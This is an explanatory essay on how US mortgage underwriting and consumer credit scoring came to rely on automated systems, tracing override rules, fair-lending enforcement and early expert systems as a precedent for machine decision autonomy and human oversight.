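# Automated mortgage underwriting and credit scoring as a precedent for machine decision autonomy

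## How a mortgage is approved and what it means for a machine to decide

Mortgage underwriting means deciding whether a loan against a home is an acceptable risk, and on what conditions. In the early 1990s, people in the United States still did most of it by hand, checking each file against written guidelines. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, released software that takes in a loan application and returns a recommendation. Fannie Mae's system is called Desktop Underwriter, and Freddie Mac's, originally Loan Prospector, is now Loan Product Advisor. Lenders adopted them as aids to human underwriters. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) estimates that by 2023 lenders were using one of these systems to underwrite around two thirds of new US mortgages.

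This happened in a large, heavily regulated industry. American lenders made $2.407 trillion of mortgages in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Top mortgage lenders post big gains in 2025 as originations grow* (2026). The industry has produced three decades of evidence about what people do when they have formal authority to overrule a machine.

### From the borrower to the investor

In a hypothetical application, a nurse who earns $7,500 a month before tax wants to buy a $400,000 house. She has saved $60,000 and needs to borrow the other $340,000. She can go to a loan officer, who works for one lender, or to a mortgage broker, who places applications with several. Either one collects her pay stubs, bank statements and credit report, and typically earns a commission only if the loan closes.

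The file then goes to an underwriter, normally an employee of the lender. A Duke University memo on the history of underwriting lists the "three Cs" that underwriters have weighed for decades: credit (her record of repaying debts), capacity (whether her income covers the payments) and collateral (what the house would sell for if she stopped paying). If the underwriter approves, the lender hands over the money.

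Many lenders then sell the loan. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) describes four linked markets, in which buyers and sellers trade houses, lenders give credit to homebuyers, brokers deal with wholesalers who pool the loans, and securities firms sell the pools to investors. Money moves along this chain in one direction and debt, which the trade calls "paper", moves in the other.

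Who takes the loss if the nurse defaults depends on where her loan ended up. *Testimony of Robert D. Broeksmit* (Broeksmit, 2026), given to Congress for the Mortgage Bankers Association, offers a rough breakdown of home lending by dollar volume since the 2008 crisis: about half goes to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, a quarter stays with banks, a fifth goes through Ginnie Mae and some 5 percent goes into private securities. A bank takes the loss on a loan it keeps, and investors in private securities bear the risk on theirs. Ginnie Mae is the federal channel for loans that agencies such as the Federal Housing Administration insure or guarantee, so much of the loss on those loans falls on government programs.

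Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bear the risk on the largest share of mortgages. Fannie Mae turns lenders' loans into mortgage-backed securities rather than lending to homebuyers itself. It guarantees the securities, so if the nurse misses a payment, the company pays the investor the shortfall. In return it collects a guaranty fee, its main source of revenue. It also passes part of the risk to mortgage insurers and other outside parties. Freddie Mac runs the same kind of business. Fannie Mae's *Fourth Quarter Full Year 2025 Financial Results Webcast* estimates the company's share of US single-family mortgage debt at 25 percent. Because the two companies refuse loans that miss their standards, lenders learned to write loans that meet them. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan note that the guidelines long served as a benchmark even for loans that lenders meant to keep or to sell elsewhere.

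A lender that has sold the nurse's loan still has a reason to care whether she repays, because it has made representations and warranties to the buyer. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates both companies, defines these in its *Representation and Warranty Framework* as the lender's assurances that a loan meets the buyer's standards, including those for underwriting and documents. Under the framework, the buyer may demand that the lender repurchase a loan that does not comply. Fannie Mae's *A2-2-01, Representations and Warranties Overview* (2020), part of the Selling Guide that binds its lenders, states that the promises survive the sale and any later resale. Most of them hold regardless of what the lender knew, so the lender is in breach even if the nurse forged her pay stubs and fooled everybody.

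Lenders learned how much this could cost from the repurchase demands that followed the 2008 crisis. The Government Accountability Office's *The Big Shift in Mortgage Lending* (2026) reports that nonbank companies now make and service most American mortgages. The risk may be more serious now because these companies have no deposits to draw on, only short-term funding, and would struggle to buy back a $340,000 loan whose borrower has stopped paying.

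### The numbers in the file

Two ratios summarize much of the nurse's application. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan divided by the value of the home. Hers is $340,000 over $400,000, or 85 percent. The debt-to-income ratio is monthly debt payments divided by gross monthly income. If she pays $2,600 a month for the mortgage, taxes and insurance, and $550 for her car and student loans, her ratio is $3,150 over $7,500, or 42 percent.

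Before the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used such ratios as what the industry calls knock-out rules, excluding any loan that broke a single limit. According to the memo from Duke University, Fannie Mae's debt-to-income ceiling for manually underwritten loans was 36 percent in 2018. Applied as a knock-out rule, that ceiling would exclude the nurse's loan because her ratio is 42 percent, however well she has paid her bills.

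A scorecard, by contrast, is a statistical model that assigns points to facts about the borrower and the loan and adds them into a risk score, so a strength can make up for a weakness. In an invented example, the borrower loses 30 points for her debt-to-income ratio, gains 50 for ten years without a late payment, and passes.

A credit score is narrower, since it draws only on the borrower's credit record. It ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on debts, so a borrower with a score of 760 ranks as safer than one with 640. FICO is the main American brand. The score is a separate tool from the underwriting system. Fannie Mae's *B3-5.1-01, General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) sets a minimum of 620 for a fixed-rate loan that a person underwrites, but no minimum for a loan that goes through Desktop Underwriter, because the software does its own analysis of the credit report.

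An automated underwriting system combines this kind of credit analysis with facts about income, savings and the loan, and returns a recommendation. In the 1990s Loan Prospector rated most conventional loans (those without government insurance) either "accept" or "caution". A lender could still make a "caution" loan that it meant to sell to Freddie Mac, but only after a person had assessed the file, which is called manual underwriting. Today Desktop Underwriter returns recommendations such as "Approve/Eligible" or "Refer with Caution", along with conditions to satisfy and "potential red flag" messages about inconsistencies. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* requires the lender to ensure the information is accurate whether or not a red flag appears.

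An override is a human decision that goes against the score or the system. If the system returns "caution" and the underwriter approves the nurse anyway because she has a signed contract for a better-paid job, that is a low-side override. It is a high-side override if the system returns "accept" but the underwriter turns her down after learning that her hospital is closing.

### When a recommendation becomes the decision

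Machine autonomy is a matter of degree. At the low end, the machine gives advice, as when an underwriter considers a credit score among thirty other facts and makes her own decision. In the middle, it makes a recommendation that people normally follow but can reject. At the high end, it makes a decision that nobody reviews, as when a card issuer's software declines an online application in two seconds. The same program can operate at any of these points, because its autonomy depends on what people do with its output.

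A lender can automate its approvals and keep people in charge of its refusals by closing every "accept" loan without further review and sending every "caution" loan to an experienced underwriter. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that some lenders in the 1990s told trade publications they worked in roughly this way, running every application through one of the systems and manually underwriting those it did not accept.

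Formal rules are a poor guide to how much a system decides. Fannie Mae's *B3-1-01, Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) requires the lender to assess each application and to "render a decision to either approve or decline" it. Under that rule, the lender always decides. Yet the same page describes Desktop Underwriter as the standard by which Fannie Mae judges the delinquency risk of every mortgage it buys, including those underwritten by people. A lender is free to disagree with the software, but Fannie Mae, which will carry the risk, still judges the loan by it. A recommendation is a de facto decision when it settles the outcome in practice while a person or firm stays formally responsible.

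The paperwork will not show whether the machine is in effect making the decision, so this has to be inferred from outward signs. The most obvious is how often people override the system. Banks have long collected these figures. OCC (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told them to review reports on the performance of overrides and stood until April 2026. But a low override rate is ambiguous. Underwriters may rarely disagree because the system is rarely wrong, or because disagreement gets them into trouble, and the same bulletin listed "excessive overrides" among the misuses of scoring that examiners had found.

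So it also matters whether the reviewer has independent information and the time to use it. Someone who sees only the recommendation and the data behind it can do little except agree. Mortgage underwriters have more information than that, at least on paper. Fannie Mae's *A2-2-05, Invalidation of Limited Waiver of Representations and Warranties* (2015) requires the lender to check the entire file for anything that Desktop Underwriter did not receive or that contradicts what it did receive. An underwriter who does this properly can judge the facts independently, but not how the software weighs them, because lenders cannot see the software's rules. She can therefore catch a false income figure much more easily than she can tell that the model gives income too little weight.

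The most telling sign is who bears the liability when the underwriter and the system disagree. Fannie Mae waives some of the lender's warranties on the borrower's creditworthiness after an "Approve/Eligible" result. Its *A2-2-04, Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* (2026) withholds that waiver from a loan the system classified as out of scope, even if the underwriter believes in the loan. An underwriter who approves a loan against the system's result does so at the lender's risk. The terms go further for self-employment income, where a lender can get relief on income calculated by an approved vendor's tool only if the lender does "not perform any manual overrides" of the result.

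### Checking the case and checking the system

Human oversight comes in two forms. In case-by-case review, a person examines an individual application before the decision takes effect. In system-level review, people examine the model and its overall results through validation, sampling, audits and tests for discrimination. Quality control after closing counts as system-level review, even though the reviewer examines individual files, because the borrower already has the loan. This review may also rely on the same model that assessed the application. When a lender's staff find that a closed loan had wrong data, Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* lets them rerun the corrected data through Desktop Underwriter to determine whether the loan still qualifies.

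Reviewing individual loan files and studying the model catch different errors. An underwriter reading a file may notice that an employer's telephone number belongs to the applicant's brother, which no study of the model would reveal. But if the model predicts two defaults in every hundred loans of a certain type and four will occur, she cannot detect the error from the files, because each one looks normal. Finding it requires comparing predictions with outcomes across many loans, after enough borrowers have had time to default. The delay matters more when many lenders share one model, because they all make the same mistake until someone corrects it.

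In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators set out what they expect of system-level review in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance describes validation, normally before a model is first used, followed by monitoring and "outcomes analysis", which compares the model's outputs with real events. It also describes "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the organization to get something changed. The last requirement is the most demanding. A validation team that can criticize a model but cannot change or stop it has no more control over it than an underwriter who always agrees with it.

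The guidance has limited reach in mortgage lending. The agencies describe it as unenforceable and expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, while nonbanks make most mortgage loans. A bank that uses Desktop Underwriter also relies on another company's proprietary model. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method, and advise banks to test how such a product performs and keep monitoring it.

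### The claim under test

This history bears on the general claim that organizations keep the machines they buy and use under closer control as the stakes rise. Here those organizations are the lenders, not the companies that buy their loans. An hour of a reviewer's time costs about the same whether it prevents a $50 mistake or a $50,000 one, so firms should give up human review first where errors cost the least and last where they cost the most. A mortgage is the largest debt most households ever take on, so if the claim is right, mortgages should be among the last consumer loans that firms let software decide.

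Bank policy contains something close to this. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, models of higher "materiality" warrant "more comprehensive and rigorous oversight". The guidance describes what banks should do and is not evidence of what they do. Materiality also depends on a model's importance to the bank, for instance the size of the portfolio it affects. A bank with a large and capable validation team could fully meet the standard without anyone reading the nurse's file. Much therefore depends on whether "closer control" means control of the single decision or of the model.

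High stakes could instead push lenders toward following the machine's recommendation. If the machine's owner relieves lenders of liability when they follow it, following becomes more attractive as the possible loss grows.

If the claim is correct, we should expect underwriters to overrule the system more often, or examine files more independently, when loans are large or risky, and case-by-case review to become stricter after costly failures. If that review declined while the sums at risk stayed just as large, that would be evidence against the claim.

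A clear decline in case-by-case review could still be interpreted in two ways. Oversight may have weakened, with people still signing files but their signatures meaning less, and no equally strong check replacing them. Or oversight may have moved from individual cases to the system, where a few specialists with good data could correct errors that thousands of underwriters could not see. Counting the people employed in each kind of review will not show which happened. If oversight moved, there should be people at the system level who had the information and authority to change the model, and who used them before the losses came in. Whether the old review was worth its cost is a separate question, because losing a check that caught very little does little harm.

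## Consumer credit scoring and the fair-lending rules that discouraged overrides, 1958 to 2005

American lenders had been scoring applicants for small consumer loans for more than thirty years before mortgage underwriters began to rely on credit scores. At many lenders, loan officers could still override the score when they saw a reason to. Regulators who enforced fair-lending laws, which also covered mortgages, came to treat that discretion as a risk.

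### Scorecards made to order

In the 1950s a credit manager at a bank or department store decided who could borrow, and much of the job was judging character. In an interview for Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022), the historian Josh Lauer describes managers trying to infer whether an applicant was organized, mature and responsible. A manager might refuse someone because he suspected them of drinking, or because of their race or sex.

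William Fair and Earl Isaac were operations researchers, who apply mathematics to the routine decisions of organizations. They founded Fair, Isaac & Company in California in 1956 with about $2,400. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon 2007) retells the company's story that it first wrote to fifty of the country's largest consumer lenders and got one reply, from American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis. Fair, Isaac had installed its first scorecards there by 1958, and by 1960 it had a system for all 800 of the client's offices. The mail-order company Spiegel's reportedly scored applicants in the 1950s too, with teams of women working punch cards and 42-pound calculators, but Fair, Isaac was the firm that made scoring into a product and kept selling it.

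To build a scorecard, analysts traveled to loan offices in shopping centers and sampled handwritten ledger cards. From each file they needed to know what the borrower had told the lender when applying and how the loan had turned out. If homeowners had repaid more often than renters, owning a home earned points, and management set the cutoff for the total. The clerks who would use the card had no calculators, so scoring relied on addition because multiplying by hand was impractical. For each question, the clerk found the applicant's answer in a printed table, wrote down the points and added up the column at the end.

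According to Poon, a lender could use the card to make as many loans as before with fewer defaults, or more loans with the same default rate. Using it was also faster than having a person vet every application, which Lauer says took too long as demand for credit surged. Headquarters could also set one cutoff for hundreds of branches whose managers had previously used their own standards.

Fair, Isaac's analysts built each scorecard for one lender because they held that a model built on one population could not be trusted on another. A department store, for example, could not rely on a bank's scorecard. Each scorecard was also based only on people the lender had already accepted. It could distinguish among those people more finely, but it was little help in judging the kinds of applicants the credit manager had always turned away.

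### The general-purpose score of 1989

Credit cards created a demand for a more portable way to assess borrowers. Bhidé (2017), in *Formulaic Transparency*, traces this to banking law, which restricted where American banks could open branches. A card let a bank lend where it could not open a branch. Bank of America issued the first bank credit card in 1958, and Citibank pioneered mass mailings of unsolicited cards in 1967. A bank that lends by mail to strangers has no branch manager who knows them, so it depends on credit bureaus, which collect repayment records from many lenders.

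The bureaus computerized those records during the 1960s and 1970s. Computer memory was scarce, so they kept facts such as how many cards a person held and dropped impressions of how responsible the person seemed. The files lost much of the information a loan officer might have used to dispute a score.

In 1989 Fair, Isaac released the FICO score, which any lender could buy ready-made, and by the end of 1991 all three national bureaus sold it. *Fair Lending Implications of Credit Scoring Systems*, a 2005 guide for bank examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), distinguishes such "bureau scores" from custom ones. A custom scorecard typically weighed eight to ten facts, which might include income, type of residence and time in the current job as well as the credit report. A bureau score used only the credit report, so a surgeon and a part-time cashier with identical repayment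 records would get the same number.

The score was less closely fitted to each lender's borrowers, but lenders could use it immediately, without years of their own data. They were still slow to adopt it. Sally Taylor, then a product manager at the company, remembers explaining scoring to mortgage brokers over many lunches. The breakthrough in mortgages came only in 1995, when Freddie Mac wrote to its lenders about using scores.

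### What the law asked of models and of people

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, after the first scorecards but before the general-purpose score. The Act now forbids lenders to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age, marital status, receipt of public assistance or the exercise of consumer-credit rights. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, Regulation B, which classify every method of deciding on credit as either "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" or "judgmental".

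To qualify for the statistical class, a lender must show that its system predicts repayment and keep checking that it still does. The evidence should normally come from the lender's own applicants. A lender with too little data may use another lender's validated system, or build one from another lender's data, until it has enough data of its own. Every other method counts as judgmental, including a table of points based on experience.

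The distinction matters most for age. A validated scorecard may use age as a general predictor and award points for it, provided that it treats applicants of 62 or over no less favorably than younger ones. A loan officer who decides by judgment may consider age only to assess a particular element of an applicant's creditworthiness, such as whether two years in a job is short for a person of 24. According to the FDIC, only a small minority of systems fell under these rules on age. One way to consider age was to use two scorecards, typically one for applicants below a cutoff between 25 and 30 and one for everybody else. The card for younger applicants gave less weight to a short credit history and more to any missed payments.

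Regulation B also requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why. A lender that uses a scorecard has to translate lost points into reasons, such as too little time at the present address. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009), a manual for federal bank examiners, tells them to check how the lender chooses those reasons. If a low score sends an applicant to a stricter review by a person and the applicant fails it, the rejection notice must also explain the low score. Refusals based on instinct are harder to defend. The manual tells examiners to be skeptical of "gut feeling" and to ask what specific fact or event lay behind it.

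*What Lenders See* (Poon 2012) follows the dispute over credit scoring through the 1970s. The National Commission on Consumer Finance endorsed scoring in 1972, but some in Congress were concerned about arbitrary action. The retailer Montgomery Ward defended the practice, and Bill Fair argued for his own vision of justice in credit. A scorecard can seem arbitrary because a fact can predict default without anyone being able to explain why.

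The Federal Reserve Board also endorsed an "effects test", now usually called disparate impact, for enforcing the Act. Under this test, a factor that looks neutral can be unlawful if it weighs more heavily on a protected group and the lender has no business need for it, or could meet the need with a less harmful factor. (Federal bank regulators stopped examining for disparate impact in 2025.) Poon concludes that scoring became "a handmaiden of oversight and administrative law". That seems right as far as it goes, because a regulator can inspect a table of points but not a credit manager's impression of an applicant.

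### Counting the overrides

The appendix to the OCC's 1997 bulletin, *Credit Scoring Models*, goes much further than the bulletin's brief warning about "excessive overrides". It divides overrides into three types. Policy overrides follow special rules set by management. Informational overrides draw on facts the model lacks, such as an applicant's large deposits at the bank. Intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling". Banks were to track each type, set a maximum rate, and measure how the resulting loans performed.

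The OCC also specified how to calculate override rates. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 700 pass the cutoff and 300 fail. If the bank turns down 35 of those who passed, its high-side rate is 35 over 700, or 5 percent. If it approves 30 of those who failed, its low-side rate is 30 over 300, or 10 percent. Some banks had kept their rates down by defining a gray band, such as 190 to 210, in which an analyst decided and nothing counted as an override. The OCC called this inappropriate and told banks to treat the top of the band as the cutoff, so approving an applicant who scored 200 counted as a low-side override.

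The burden of proof fell on people who overrode the model, since banks were to phase out, as soon as possible, overrides "not demonstrated to be effective". Yet the appendix gives a good reason to allow some overrides. A high override rate may reveal that the model is missing an important factor, and a bank that allows none loses that signal.

It needs such signals because a scorecard can fail while appearing to work. In the OCC's example, a score of 200 originally meant 60 good accounts for every bad one, but after conditions worsen, it means only 30. People with higher scores are still safer than those with lower scores, so the model remains valid by the usual test, even though the rate of bad accounts at that score has roughly doubled.

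"Disparate treatment" means treating similar applicants differently because of race or another forbidden ground. According to the appendix, if the score alone decides, giving different answers to applicants with different scores is not disparate treatment, because those applicants are by definition not similar. Disparate treatment becomes possible once a bank permits overrides, and the OCC said that examiners would "focus particularly" on overrides.

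In December 1999, a reader of a compliance newsletter asked whether examiners became suspicious when a lender overrode more than 10 percent of scores. Compliance Action's *Question & Answer* (1999) replied, "You are more or less right," but described the threshold as word on the street and found it nowhere in the written procedures. It recommended that lenders start an internal audit at 5 percent or less. It also offered a test of loan officers. If a disproportionate number of the loans in collection are ones that the system would have refused, "the system works (and the loan officer doesn't)". This test can mislead because applicants below the cutoff should default more often than those above it, even when the officer chooses well among them. An officer has added something if the applicants she picked default less often than their scores predict, and a count of bad loans does not show that.

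### Deposit Guaranty

The newsletter's reader had reason to worry, because three months earlier, on September 29, 1999, the Justice Department had sued Deposit Guaranty National Bank of Mississippi and settled the same day. It was the department's first discrimination case about underwriting that relied partly on a credit scoring system, according to the department's *Deposit Guaranty National Bank to Settle Allegations of Lending Discrimination* (1999).

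The loans were for home improvements and averaged about $5,000. The bank scored about two thirds of the applications on a custom scorecard, and its loan officers had broad discretion to override the result. The Justice Department's *Complaint* gives denial rates for 1995 to 1997 that combine scored and unscored applications. The bank denied 8.9 percent of white applicants (493 of 5,513) and 32.0 percent of Black applicants (830 of 2,597).

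Those raw rates prove little by themselves, since the two groups may have differed in income or credit history. The charge rested on an OCC analysis of applicants to the scored program, which found that Black applicants were at least three times as likely to be rejected as white applicants who were alike on the bank's other underwriting factors. The Justice Department alleged that officers applied their criteria inconsistently, documented them poorly and were inadequately monitored. According to the FDIC's later summary, white applicants were significantly more likely than Black applicants to be approved despite a failing score, and significantly less likely to be rejected despite a passing one.

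The bank denied all of it, and no court ever ruled on the evidence. The OCC's *Appeal of Potential Violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1999) probably records some of the dispute. It concerns an unnamed large bank with the same product, the same kind of scoring and a referral to the Justice Department at about the same time. Examiners first compared individual files of Black and white applicants and found the results inconclusive. Only a regression across many files showed race to be a significant factor. The bank objected that the model omitted two key underwriting factors and that the result was no longer significant at the 95 percent level if one application was removed. The OCC's ombudsman was not persuaded. Whoever was right about the statistics, trained examiners looking specifically for discrimination had not been able to settle the question by comparing individual files.

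Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, the bank paid $3 million into a compensation fund. The parties based that sum on an average of $12,000 for each wrongly denied application, which implies about 250 people. The average loan was less than half of that $12,000. A bank that approved a $5,000 loan and recovered nothing would have lost less than this settlement cost it for one questionable refusal. A bank's lawyers can make that comparison without considering whether loan officers are good judges of credit.

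The agreement also barred branch loan officers from exercising subjective discretion over these loans while it was in force. First American had already removed that discretion when it bought the bank in May 1998, so the settlement kept in place a change made in the merger. People remained part of the process. A central office evaluated every application, senior underwriters reviewed every denial again, and a small number of managers could still override a score, within a cap. Committees reviewed the decisions weekly and the overall lending figures each quarter. Human control over these $5,000 loans was closer than before, more because of the threat of a lawsuit than because of the size of the loans.

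### The examiner's guide of 2005

The FDIC's guide set out a procedure based on the lessons of such cases. The examiner first asks the lender what criteria it uses. If they include a credit score, the examiner then finds out whether it is a bureau score or a custom score.

The guide lets the examiner skip reviewing the model if the lender uses a bureau score. This is because the lender did not build the model or enter the data, so it had no chance to discriminate through either, and because public information confirms that bureau scores exclude age, the other prohibited factors and any possible proxies for them. The examiner instead reviews overrides and any other criteria the lender applies.

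A custom score requires more work from examiners and lenders. The examiner obtains a list of the variables and checks whether any is a forbidden factor or a proxy for one. Associates National Bank, for example, had set a higher cutoff for people who applied on Spanish-language forms, and the Justice Department treated the form's language as a proxy for ethnicity in a case it settled in 2001. If the system considers age, the lender must produce its validation records, which go to specialists in Washington. Examiners also look at how staff enter the data, since a lender could count overtime pay for white applicants but only base salary for Hispanic ones.

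On overrides, the guide warns that the more discretion staff have, and the more staff who have it, "the greater the risk that the discretion will be exercised discriminatorily". Examiners analyze low-side overrides (approvals of applicants with failing scores) separately from high-side overrides (refusals of applicants with passing scores), because a combined rate can hide unequal treatment. If a bank overrode 10 percent of scores for white applicants and 10 percent for Black applicants, the rates would match even if every override for white applicants were an approval and every one for Black applicants a refusal. Under the later interagency manual, examiners take the reason a white applicant with a failing score got a loan, and look for minority applicants with the same or better scores whom the bank refused even though that reason also applied to them.

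The bureau score, the most widely shared scoring model, received the least scrutiny for discrimination. A lender that bought one and never overrode it gave a fair-lending examiner very little to examine. Regulation B did not require lenders to validate a scoring system that ignored age, though the FDIC considered validation good risk management. The OCC did expect banks to validate purchased models, including bureau scorecards, and *OCC Finds Growing Trend in Flawed Credit Score Models* (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2001) reports that OCC examiners were finding more and more fundamentally flawed models.

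### Did regulation remove the loan officer's discretion?

Amar Bhidé, a professor at Tufts University, thinks fair-lending examiners gave lenders incentives to use generic scores and to forbid departures from them, and that lenders responded to both. He reports that large American banks with nationwide branches allow local staff no discretionary overrides, while smaller lenders, who hope to escape notice, take more chances. Competition should have led some lenders to make money by looking more closely at people whose scores understated their reliability, but Bhidé finds hardly any in consumer credit who did.

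He supports the argument with two comparisons. In the United States, small businesses that do not suit a statistical model can turn to small banks that will study their circumstances, and he says the fair-lending rules do not apply to business borrowers. In Europe, he surveyed eleven large banks, ten through interviews and one through a case study. Anti-discrimination rules were not a daily concern there, and he found almost no use of generic scores and at least some room for overrides. A German banker told him that staff reviewed about 10 percent of the refusals based on low scores, partly because German law did not let a bank deny credit on a score alone.

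The OCC and FDIC documents confirm that the incentives he describes existed. The FDIC newsletter *Implementing a Fair Lending Action Plan to Manage Discretion in Credit Decisions* has since maintained that discretion is neither prohibited nor "discouraged when appropriate controls are in place", but it adds that more discretion "warrants heightened scrutiny". A bank with hundreds of branches would have to pay for those controls at each one.

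Whether the incentives were decisive is much less certain. Bhidé relies largely on interviews for what American lenders did and why, and a banker may find it more comfortable to blame regulators than to say that branch staff were expensive or unreliable. The comparison with small-business lending also has a legal problem, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "covers all credit transactions", including loans to firms, according to the FDIC's guide. At most, enforcement differs, since lenders must record the race of mortgage applicants, while for other loans examiners may have to guess it from surnames. The OCC was already describing small-business scoring as an established practice in 1997, and Bhidé himself says that large banks restrict local discretion in small-business lending too. If the rules are absent there, as he believes, something else must explain the restriction.

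His European evidence is also more mixed than the summary suggests. One Dutch bank capped branch overrides at 2 percent of applications. A French bank let retailers override about 5 percent of automatic rejections but allowed no appeal on web applications. Executives at a Swiss bank said there was "no possibility" of an override on a mortgage, and at a British bank the branches could never overrule the model. These banks had little to fear from fair-lending examiners but still limited their branches' discretion. Where European banks did welcome overrides, they usually knew the customer. The Swiss bank issued about 97 percent of its credit cards to existing customers. An American issuer mailing cards to strangers had no similar knowledge to weigh against a score.

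Cost is the obvious rival explanation. The FDIC's guide attributes the spread of scoring to savings in time and administration and to greater consistency, and lenders had already been buying scorecards for sixteen years when the 1974 Act passed. Investor demand is another explanation. Bhidé points out that people who buy pools of loans prefer a score that the lender cannot manipulate, because they fear that a lender with private knowledge will keep the good loans and sell them the bad ones. He treats this preference as a consequence of the rules, but a lender that wanted to sell its loans would have had reason to ban overrides even without pressure from examiners.

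Bhidé grants that the fair-lending rules have plausibly made credit more available to minorities and women, but he argues that coarser screening refuses some people who would have repaid and may raise rates for creditworthy borrowers, including members of those same groups. But the discretion that the rules restrained had also allowed discrimination. The old credit managers had rejected people for their race, and at Deposit Guaranty, if the government's analysis was sound, officers overrode the scorecard mainly to help white applicants. One bank's settlement cannot establish how officers behaved elsewhere, but it makes it hard to assume that human review was protecting the applicants who most needed protection.

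Cost and regulation both gave lenders a reason not to override credit scores on small loans. An afternoon of an underwriter's time costs too much for a $5,000 application, and no bank wants to defend the resulting decision in court. Mortgages separate the two explanations, because a loan of $100,000 or more can easily cover the cost of that afternoon. If lenders also stopped overriding automated decisions on mortgages, the cost of the underwriter's time would not be enough to explain it.

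## Statistical models against human underwriters, 1990 to 2000

Cost and fair-lending law help explain why lenders stopped overriding scores on small loans. For mortgages, a third possible reason is that underwriters were worse than statistical models at predicting who would default. If so, an afternoon of an underwriter's time was not worth paying for, even on a $340,000 loan. The best-known evidence comes from about 1,000 mortgages that Freddie Mac bought in 1995. Underwriters and statistical models both rated the loans, and Freddie Mac then tracked which borrowers fell behind.

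The first people to write mortgage underwriting software treated experienced underwriters as the standard and tried to copy them rather than compete with them.

### Software that copied underwriters

So many homeowners refinanced in 1992 and 1993 that lenders could not keep up. Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003) recall in *Automated Underwriting* that borrowers had trouble reaching a lender by phone and that approved loans took two months on average to close.

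Countrywide, a California mortgage lender, was already working with IBM on CLUES, an expert system, which is a program that stores the rules a specialist uses and applies them to new cases. According to American Banker's *IBM, Countrywide to Offer Expert System for Mortgages*, Countrywide serviced $17 billion of loans in mid-1991, wanted to reach $80 billion by 1996, and hoped to handle the extra volume without hiring more operators. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that the developers of CLUES derived its rules from watching expert underwriters make decisions and did not statistically analyze how loans had turned out. The company had no plan to change its lending standards.

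Countrywide began using CLUES in February 1993. *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System* (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, 1995) explains that the system used selected facts from the application, the credit report and the appraisal to either approve a loan or send it to a human underwriter. Countrywide funded the loans CLUES approved with no further review. By early 1995 the system was processing more than 8,500 loans a month in over 300 branches. So at least one large lender had stopped reviewing many of its approvals case by case before Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac released a system. Countrywide did this without any evidence that software predicted default better than people, because it was satisfied with software that made the same decisions its own experts would have made.

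GE's mortgage insurance business built a similar system called GENIUS. A mortgage insurer covers part of the lender's loss on loans with small down payments, so it underwrites each loan again. *GENIUS Automated Underwriting System* (Golibersuch, Towne and Wiebe, 1995) reports that the team considered statistical scoring and rejected it. The team thought a score would handle mitigating circumstances badly and could not be used to explain a decision to a customer. A score also relied on past data, whereas an underwriter might know that the local economy was about to get worse.

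They asked an expert underwriter to fill in spreadsheets instead. For each part of the file, such as the borrower's assets, she rated sample combinations of facts from excellent to poor. She usually covered 5 to 10 percent of the possible combinations, and an algorithm then found weights that reproduced her ratings. When a computed rating differed from hers, she reviewed the difference. The finished system recommended approval, a minor review, an in-depth review or a decline, and listed its reasons.

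GE measured the quality of GENIUS mainly by how often its underwriters agreed with it. They agreed with 90 percent of all recommendations and 98 percent of recommendations to approve. Some of this agreement may have been deference, because the recommendation was on the first screen an underwriter saw when she opened a file. Golibersuch and colleagues write that many underwriters were skeptical at first and came to rely heavily on the system over two years. But the overall agreement rate stayed at 90 percent throughout, which counts somewhat against deference as the main explanation.

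Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter in June 1995. Fannie Mae's staff called it an expert system too, and McDonald, Pepe and colleagues (1997) describe it in *Desktop Underwriter* as a mixture of heuristics (rules of thumb) and statistics. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that the early versions mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines. The company hoped to cut the cost of making a mortgage by $1,000 and the time from eight weeks to five days, and applying the old rules faster could help with both.

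### Why copying came to look like a dead end

*Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, by Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, recounts the history of these systems and calls them a dead end. Underwriting was harder to automate than it had looked. Much of the work consisted of checking ratios against limits, but those checks settled only the applications that met every limit. When an applicant missed one, the underwriter had to judge from experience whether something else in the file made up for it. The developers of CLUES described underwriting as "an art that is taught from one generation of underwriters to the next".

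Most mortgage applications required an underwriter's judgment. In *Credit Risk, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Home Mortgages*, Avery, Bostic and colleagues cite a study of home-purchase applications in Boston, which found that more than 80 percent of applicants had a weakness in their credit history or failed some other standard. A program that could handle only applications without such problems would have left most of them undecided.

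A model that copied an underwriter perfectly would also have copied her faults, and there was good reason to think she had some, because mortgage defaults are rare and come late. Avery and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, report that of nearly 425,000 loans made between 1975 and 1983 and bought by Freddie Mac, 2.16 percent had defaulted by the end of 1992. An underwriter who approved 1,000 such loans would have had about 22 defaults to learn from, compared with about 9,000 in the full set, and many would have come years after she last saw the file. She might have had only one or two cases relevant to whether a large down payment makes up for a late car payment.

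An underwriter may therefore have spent years learning what other underwriters would approve without learning much about default. William Makuch, an industry specialist whom Foote and colleagues quote, wrote in 1998 that the early systems had brought speed and consistency, but that by 1995 "their accuracy was seriously questioned". The systems' builders had given little thought to whether the manual method was the best one.

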